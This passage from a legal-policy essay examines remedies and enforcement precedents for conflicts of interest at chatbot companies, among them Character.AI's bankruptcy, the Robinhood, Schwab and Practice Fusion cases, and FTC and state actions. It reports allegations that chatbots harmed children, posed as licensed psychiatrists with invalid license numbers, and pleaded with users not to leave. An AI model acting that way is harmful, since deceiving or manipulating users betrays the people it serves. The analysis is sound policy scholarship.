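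Arbitration could matter more to the woman than either defense. Operators' terms of service often require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up class actions. Without a class action, the $18 million claim would shrink to $180 for one person, and few people would arbitrate over that. But California's supreme court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a company can't make consumers give up the right to seek an order protecting the public, so she could probably still seek an order to stop the practice.

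Children and bereaved families have more grounds to contest a chatbot company's terms of service. In most states a minor can cancel a contract, and in many a wrongful-death claim belongs to relatives who never accepted the terms. Companies may still try to enforce the terms against them. A Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration under a contract her son accepted at 15, and had argued that it owed at most $100. The company denied claiming any such limit.

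### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A plaintiff who wins a lawsuit still has to collect the money. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. People with claims must then file them with the bankruptcy court, and they usually share whatever remains after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid.

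Character.AI may have little money to pay injury claims. A new investment company, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won a license to some of the technology for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash. If Disney pays in cash, the two sales will raise about $45 million in cash, which is less than the company's debt even before a court values any remaining injury claims. Insurance might pay some of those claims. Faisal writes that the court would consider the sales on December 7 and 8.

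The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances," according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms generally doesn't inherit old lawsuits. Disney reportedly asked Character.AI to go bankrupt for that reason, according to *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026), a summary of a Wired investigation. The new owner would still have to answer for harm the chatbots cause while it runs them.

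Injured users may do better against other defendants. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan can't block objecting claimants from suing people or companies that haven't filed for bankruptcy themselves. Character.AI's bankruptcy therefore shouldn't protect Google or the founders, though a plaintiff would have to prove that they share responsibility.

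If a chatbot company goes bankrupt, a loyalty claim could in theory put a user ahead of its other creditors. If a court decides that the company, as a fiduciary, holds its profits from disloyalty in trust for her, she can argue that the money never belonged to the company. Bankruptcy judges resist this argument because paying her would leave less for the other creditors. She would also have to trace the money through the company's accounts.

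### A duty of care instead

The cases so far have relied on a duty of care, not a duty of loyalty, and some reformers would build on that. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) asks Congress to make chatbot companies take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to test for such harm, publish the results, and answer in court if they failed. The advocacy group points out that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and that a teenager can move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

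The group recognizes the conflict of interest, citing leaked documents in which Meta planned to have its chatbots message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention." Its proposal would require Meta to look for and prevent foreseeable harm to children, but would otherwise let the company keep trying to bring them back.

In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) propose a wider duty that would protect adults too. They argue that an operator gains from users' reliance while families and public services bear much of the burden, as with pollution, and that the operator has far more power in the relationship than a user does. In their view, a list of banned features can't deal with harm that builds up over months.

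Fraser and colleagues therefore want the duty to be open-ended. Britain set out to impose a broad duty of care on online platforms, but they say pressure for certainty turned it into specific rules that protect any company that follows them. Under their proposal, regulators and companies would still write detailed guidance, but following it would not prove that a company had met its duty. Operators would call such a duty vague, but Fraser and colleagues answer that courts can limit it with ideas they already have, such as reasonableness.

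Their proposal overlaps with a duty of loyalty. It would require operators to prevent foreseeable harm and to "act in users' best interests," which is close to what a fiduciary owes. They treat other scholars' proposals for a fiduciary duty for companion chatbots as a similar idea. They also doubt that private lawsuits are enough, since many users don't have the money or time to sue or can't bear the distress.

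A duty of care suits the cases that families have brought, because they don't have to prove a selfish motive or a relationship of trust. It would do much less for the woman whose chatbot told her to wait. She can show from the operator's records why it chose that chatbot, but a negligence claim would require her to show that a counselor would have saved her marriage, which she can't do.

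## Enforcement precedents against firms, apps and software

A regulator could act on the operator's records without proving that a counselor would have helped the user more. In finance and medicine, regulators have punished firms whose software steered customers or doctors in ways that made the firm money. No regulator appears to have penalized an AI company for a conflict of interest as such, so anyone bringing that case would have to argue from the finance and medical cases.

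### Robinhood's confetti

Robinhood is a broker whose customers trade through a phone app and pay no commission. Part of its revenue is payment for order flow, the money trading firms pay it for sending them its customers' orders. It earns more when customers trade more often, so it has much the same interest as the commissioned brokers that the churning rules restrain.

The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024) lists the app features the state objected to. Digital confetti fell after a customer's first trade. New customers scratched off an imitation lottery ticket to reveal a free share. People waiting for a debit card could move up the waitlist by tapping a picture of the card up to 1,000 times a day, after which they saw a message to come back the next day. Some customers who had just deposited money got a notification that began "Choosing stocks is hard" and led to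 a list of the stocks whose prices were changing most.

About half of Robinhood's customers had never invested before, and the median account held about $240. More than 200 customers who reported no investment experience averaged at least five trades a day, and 25 of them made a combined 125,790 trades. These figures don't show that the confetti caused the trading, since some people would probably have traded compulsively on a plainer app.

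Massachusetts can punish registered brokers for "unethical or dishonest conduct." In March 2020 William Galvin, the state official in charge of securities regulation, defined that phrase to include breaching a fiduciary duty when giving investment advice. His rule requires brokers to avoid conflicts of interest where they reasonably can, eliminate those they can't avoid, and mitigate the rest. They must also give advice without regard to anyone's interests except the customer's, and disclosing a conflict isn't enough by itself. The rule closely resembles the ranking Lange describes, except that a broker who can't eliminate a conflict may mitigate it and continue advising the customer.

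Galvin's office accused Robinhood of breaking the rule, and Robinhood sued to have the rule struck down, winning in the trial court but losing in the state's highest court. Justice Wendlandt (2023), in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth & another*, held that the legislature had given Galvin the power to make the rule. The court reasoned that brokers had moved from carrying out trades into giving advice, that many customers no longer knew what a broker owed them, and that the SEC's Regulation Best Interest did not prevent a state from demanding more.

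The court did not decide whether Robinhood had broken the rule. Robinhood maintained that its customers direct their own trading and that it gives no advice, while the state argued that lists such as "100 Most Popular" amounted to recommendations. No court ruled on this because Robinhood settled in January 2024 for $7.5 million, about $15 for each Massachusetts account it had when the case began. The settlement also covered an investigation into a 2021 data breach.

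Robinhood's settlement with Massachusetts is based on the general ban on unethical conduct and a failure to supervise the app's features, and does not cite the fiduciary rule. Robinhood admitted the facts about the data breach but neither admitted nor denied those about the app, and a spokesperson denied that any part of it was "gamified," according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges* (2024). The case is therefore a precedent for a state's power to impose a duty of loyalty on an app company, but it does not establish that engagement features breach that duty.

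The settlement permanently bars Robinhood in Massachusetts from using celebratory images tied to how often people trade, features that imitate games of chance, or the tapping game. An independent consultant had to check the changes and review how the app treats inexperienced customers. A regulator could write similar terms for a chatbot that awards points for daily visits. But the settlement did not restrict payments for order flow, so Robinhood still earns more when people trade more, and it can look for subtler ways to encourage trading.

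The Massachusetts rule covers brokers in other states who serve Massachusetts customers online (Brumme, 2024, *SJC Holds Broker-Dealers Serving Massachusetts Customers to a Fiduciary Standard*), so an operator being based in San Francisco would not be much of an obstacle. The bigger obstacle is that chatbot operators, unlike brokers, don't register with anyone. The court compared Galvin's power to the state attorney general's power to define "unfair" and "deceptive" business practices, including practices nobody had thought of when the legislature passed the law. An attorney general could try to write a loyalty rule for chatbots on that basis. The operator would have trouble using Robinhood's defense, because a chatbot that tells a woman to wait before seeing a counselor is plainly giving advice.

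### Schwab's cash allocations

In 2015 the brokerage Charles Schwab launched a robo-adviser that automatically sorted clients into portfolios and kept part of their money in cash. Schwab advertised that it charged no advisory or hidden fees. It moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest borrowers paid and the interest clients received.

Suppose a client has a $50,000 portfolio and the software keeps 10% of it in cash. If the investments earn 6% and the cash earns 0.5%, she gives up $275 a year, the same amount as if Schwab had charged a 0.55% fee, though no fee appears on her statement.

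Schwab's analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would earn clients less without reducing their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). In its disclosures, Schwab attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology." The SEC's head of enforcement, Gurbir Grewal, said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make."

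Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to clients without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million was their gains plus interest, and the other $135 million was a penalty. A firm that only returns its gains ends up no worse off than if it had behaved, so adding a penalty more than twice as large is a considerably better deterrent.

The closest precedent for an engagement target involves a company that set its software to invest clients' money in a way that earned the company more, although its own analyses showed that clients would earn less under most market conditions. The operator that released the less helpful of two chatbots because more people came back to it made a similar choice.

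But the SEC charged Schwab's subsidiaries under the antifraud provisions of the Investment Advisers Act for what they failed to tell clients. It did not claim that an adviser may never put clients' cash in its own bank. The act also covers only investment advice, so it could apply to a chatbot that picks someone's investments for pay, but not to advice about a marriage.

Clients had also sued Schwab, but six days before the SEC's announcement, a federal judge in California dismissed their class action alleging that Schwab had breached its fiduciary duty by keeping too much of their money in cash (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). One dismissal doesn't prove much, but the SEC does have an easier task than private plaintiffs because, after *Capital Gains*, it doesn't have to show that any client lost money.

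### Practice Fusion's paid prompts

Practice Fusion sold software that doctors used to keep patients' records. The software also showed alerts during appointments, such as a reminder to assess a patient's pain. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more of the opioid maker's long-acting drugs. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

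Practice Fusion admitted this in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but later drop them if the company keeps to the terms. It paid over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, and another $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The civil claims included allegations about 13 other sponsored alerts and about false statements made to get its software certified. They remain allegations except where they overlap with the company's admissions.

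Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with violating the Anti-Kickback Statute, a federal law against paying people to influence purchases that Medicare and other federal health programs cover. The law doesn't require prosecutors to prove that a patient was harmed or that the advice was bad. The Justice Department said the alerts had not always reflected accepted medical standards, but even an accurate alert would have been no defense if the company had taken money to steer prescriptions with it. The statute therefore punishes a conflict of interest more directly than the law in the Schwab case did.

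Practice Fusion's alerts were much simpler than a language model, but the statute doesn't depend on the technology. A chatbot operator that took a drugmaker's money to recommend its drug to Medicare patients could face the same charge. The statute doesn't cover a hotel's payment to recommend a couples' retreat, because no federal health program pays for the retreat. It also doesn't cover an operator's interest in return visits, since nobody is paying the operator for a referral.

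Practice Fusion could still run sponsored alerts, but it had to hire an independent organization to review and approve each one before doctors saw it. That works for an alert with fixed wording. A chatbot composes each reply anew, so a reviewer would have to approve the sponsor's instructions and then test a large sample of the resulting replies.

### BetterHelp and counseling data

BetterHelp connects people with human therapists online. New customers fill in a questionnaire about their mental health, and the company promised to use or disclose such information only for limited purposes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that BetterHelp gave customers' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. One aim was to find similar people who might want counseling, according to State AG Report's *BetterHelp to Pay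 $7.8 Million for Allegedly Divulging Private Health Data*.

BetterHelp paid $7.8 million toward partial refunds in a 2023 settlement with the FTC but said that settling was not an admission of wrongdoing, Fortune (2023) reported. It was the first time the FTC had returned money to people whose health data a company had compromised. The order forbids BetterHelp to share health data for advertising and requires it to get customers' express consent before giving their information to certain third parties for any purpose. BetterHelp must also ask the companies that received the data to delete it.

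The FTC used Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in almost every kind of business. It is the only American law among these precedents that already covers every commercial chatbot company, whatever its users ask about. It has two weaknesses as a rule against conflicts of interest. First, a conflict can exist without being deceptive or unfair under the law. A practice is deceptive only if it misleads people, and unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Second, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, although it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order.

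The BetterHelp case concerned how the company handled users' confidential information, not whether its therapists gave worse advice so that it could sell more ads. An operator that kept this information private could still choose its chatbot based on how often users return.

### Whether honesty would have been enough

A fiduciary can't always cure a conflict by disclosing it, as the rules for therapists show. The four cases differ on this point.

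| Case | What the law prohibited | Would an honest notice have avoided the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Unethical conduct by a registered broker | Probably not, for features such as the confetti |
| Schwab | Misleading clients of an investment adviser | Probably, if clients had understood it and agreed |
| Practice Fusion | Payments to influence federally funded care | No |
| BetterHelp | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Probably, if customers had clearly consented |

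Schwab and BetterHelp were most exposed because of what they had told people. This could matter for chatbots because OpenAI promises that it optimizes ChatGPT's answers for helpfulness alone. If an operator made such a promise and then chose its next model by how often users came back, the FTC could argue that the promise was deceptive, with the company's test results as the main evidence. An operator that had promised nothing would be safer, so this kind of enforcement gives companies a reason to say less about how they choose their models.

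### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

In July 2023 the SEC proposed *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, a rule that would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate certain conflicts in the technology they use with investors, or neutralize their effect. Disclosing those conflicts would not have been enough. The SEC listed chatbots, streaks, badges and celebrations for trading among the practices that led it to examine the issue.

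The SEC's reasoning applies well beyond finance. Without anyone intending it, an algorithm might drift toward recommending whatever earns the firm most, or learn from data already biased that way. The firm's chatbot and notifications could then spread the biased advice to many customers before anyone noticed. The SEC therefore wanted the rule to cover firms that unintentionally put their own interests first, and designs that nudge people as well as explicit recommendations.

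A firm would have had to find any use of the technology "that takes into consideration an interest of" the firm, decide whether that use put the firm's interest ahead of investors', and if so, remove the conflict or its effect. It would also have had to test its technology, write policies and keep records.

Suppose a similar rule had covered the operator that released version B of its chatbot because 52% of test users came back, compared with 49% for version A. The return rate reflects the company's interest in renewals, so using it to choose a version would probably count as a conflict. To find out whether version B put that interest ahead of users', the operator would have had to do the follow-up interviews it skipped, which would have shown that fewer people were better off with version B. To comply, it could then have stopped using the return rate or released only versions that did at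 least as well as the old one in interviews, but adding a notice to the settings page would not have been enough.

The proposal had many opponents. Commissioner Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, argued that it would cover far too much. It defined "covered technology" as any function, algorithm, model or similar process that predicts or guides investors' behavior, and the SEC acknowledged that this could include a spreadsheet for allocating assets. Peirce thought small firms would give up useful tools rather than pay for the reviews. The SEC estimated that the reviews would initially take 25 hours for a firm with simple technology and 350 for one with complex technology. Peirce found these estimates hard to believe given how much the rule demanded.

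This is Peirce's most persuasive objection. The SEC would have let firms with simple tools take simpler steps, but a firm would still have had to work out which of its formulas were covered. A chatbot rule could avoid most of this problem by naming the measures it prohibits, such as session length and return visits, instead of covering every process that influences what people do.

Peirce also asked how a firm could be sure that it had found one conflicted factor among the thousands in a model or its data. A chatbot's operator probably couldn't be sure, at least by examining the model. But the operator can know that it chose the model by return rate without understanding how the model works, because its employees made that choice and recorded the numbers.

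Commissioner Peirce's deepest objection was that giving up on disclosure treated investors as "powerless pawns." The experiments on disclosed conflicts weaken this argument, because many participants followed biased advice even after learning about the bias.

In a letter quoted by Rep. Wagner's office, members of Congress objected that the rule would apply whether or not a firm gave personalized advice, and said the SEC should ask Congress for permission if it wanted to regulate technology. Peirce argued that advisers' fiduciary duties and Regulation Best Interest already required firms to deal with their conflicts. That is a fair point about finance, but most chatbot operators have no such duties.

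The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) withdrew the proposal that June, along with 13 others from the previous administration. The commission did not judge the idea itself and said only that it would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reported that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group that had complained of broad and prescriptive burdens, welcomed the decision.

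Even if the SEC had adopted the rule, it would have covered only brokers and investment advisers, not ChatGPT or Replika. It is now useful mainly as a draft that shows how a regulator could write Lange's demand to eliminate or neutralize conflicts as a rule for software, and which parts of the wording companies would attack.

### What a licensing board can do

A client who thinks her therapist has exploited her can complain to the state licensing board without hiring a lawyer or proving a financial loss. The board investigates and, if it finds enough evidence, brings a formal charge, which usually leads to a settlement or a hearing. It can reprimand the therapist, order supervision or more training, put her on probation, or suspend or revoke her license. Revocation can be mandatory, as in California, where a decision finding that a psychologist had sexual contact with a patient must revoke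 the license.

Unlike a lawsuit that ends in a payment, revoking a therapist's license protects people who never complained, because the therapist can no longer legally treat anyone in that state.

A licensing board's sanctions don't work against an operator, which has no license to revoke. A board also judges what one professional did with one client, whereas an operator that chooses a chatbot by how often users return affects a million users without dealing with any of them individually. The board might discipline a psychologist who worked for the operator and helped design the chatbot, but only for her own conduct. It would have no authority over the company or the product manager who chose the return rate as a target.

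Licensing boards have some power over people who practice without a license. California's boards can fine them up to $5,000, and any state can ask a court to order them to stop. But either step requires showing that the chatbot practiced a licensed profession or claimed to, and a companion chatbot that talks with a user about their marriage every night may do neither.

### Federal inquiries into chatbot companies

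Most official action against chatbot companies so far consists of questions and allegations. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. Among other things, the commission asked how they make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release.

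The question about engagement directly concerns the conflict of interest. But the FTC issued these orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, so the orders are neither accusations nor findings of wrongdoing. The companies have to answer, and the commission may use what it learns in a later case.

The FTC's 2026 subpoenas are more serious because they are part of an investigation of possible violations. In October the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Nothing in these reports suggests that the commission has asked how either company uses return visits to choose its models, and it has not charged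 either company.

### Suits by Kentucky and Pennsylvania

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, in January 2026. The state accuses the company of exposing children to sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves while presenting the app as safe. The suit rests mainly on Kentucky's consumer protection law, which, like Section 5, prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. A state bringing such a case may well cite the company's interest in keeping children talking, but only as a motive for its conduct. Proving a conflict of interest is neither necessary nor sufficient for Kentucky to win.

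Pennsylvania sued the same company later that year, relying on its licensing law instead. The state alleges that characters on the app posed as medical professionals, including one that claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. It is asking a court to stop this as the unlawful practice of medicine. The company has no license to revoke, so a court order is the nearest equivalent to a board revoking a psychiatrist's license. If Pennsylvania wins, the app's characters will have to stop claiming to be doctors, but they could still plead with users not to leave.

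Character Technologies' bankruptcy makes both cases less certain. A bankruptcy filing doesn't stop a government from enforcing its public safety and consumer laws, so the states can continue to seek orders and have a court set penalties, but they can't collect those penalties outside the bankruptcy. A court order against the old company might not bind the app's new owner, so the states may have to sue again if the characters don't change.

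### Italy's fine on Replika

Italy's data protection authority has gone further against a companion chatbot than any of these American agencies. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, gave them an inadequate privacy notice, and did not check users' ages, even though Luka said it excluded minors. These are an authority's findings, unlike the claims in the Kentucky and Pennsylvania suits.

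The authority fined Luka for breaking the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, not for encouraging people to depend on Replika or profiting from their dependence. The case against BetterHelp also concerned its handling of personal information.

European data law might still apply to an engagement target. It requires companies to tell people each purpose for which they use their data and to have a legal basis for each one. An operator that used what people confided in its chatbot to train it to bring them back more often would have to state that purpose. If it didn't ask for consent, it would probably claim a "legitimate interest", which the law allows only if users' interests and rights don't outweigh it. A regulator would then have to weigh what the company gains from frequent, long-term use against the harm to the user.
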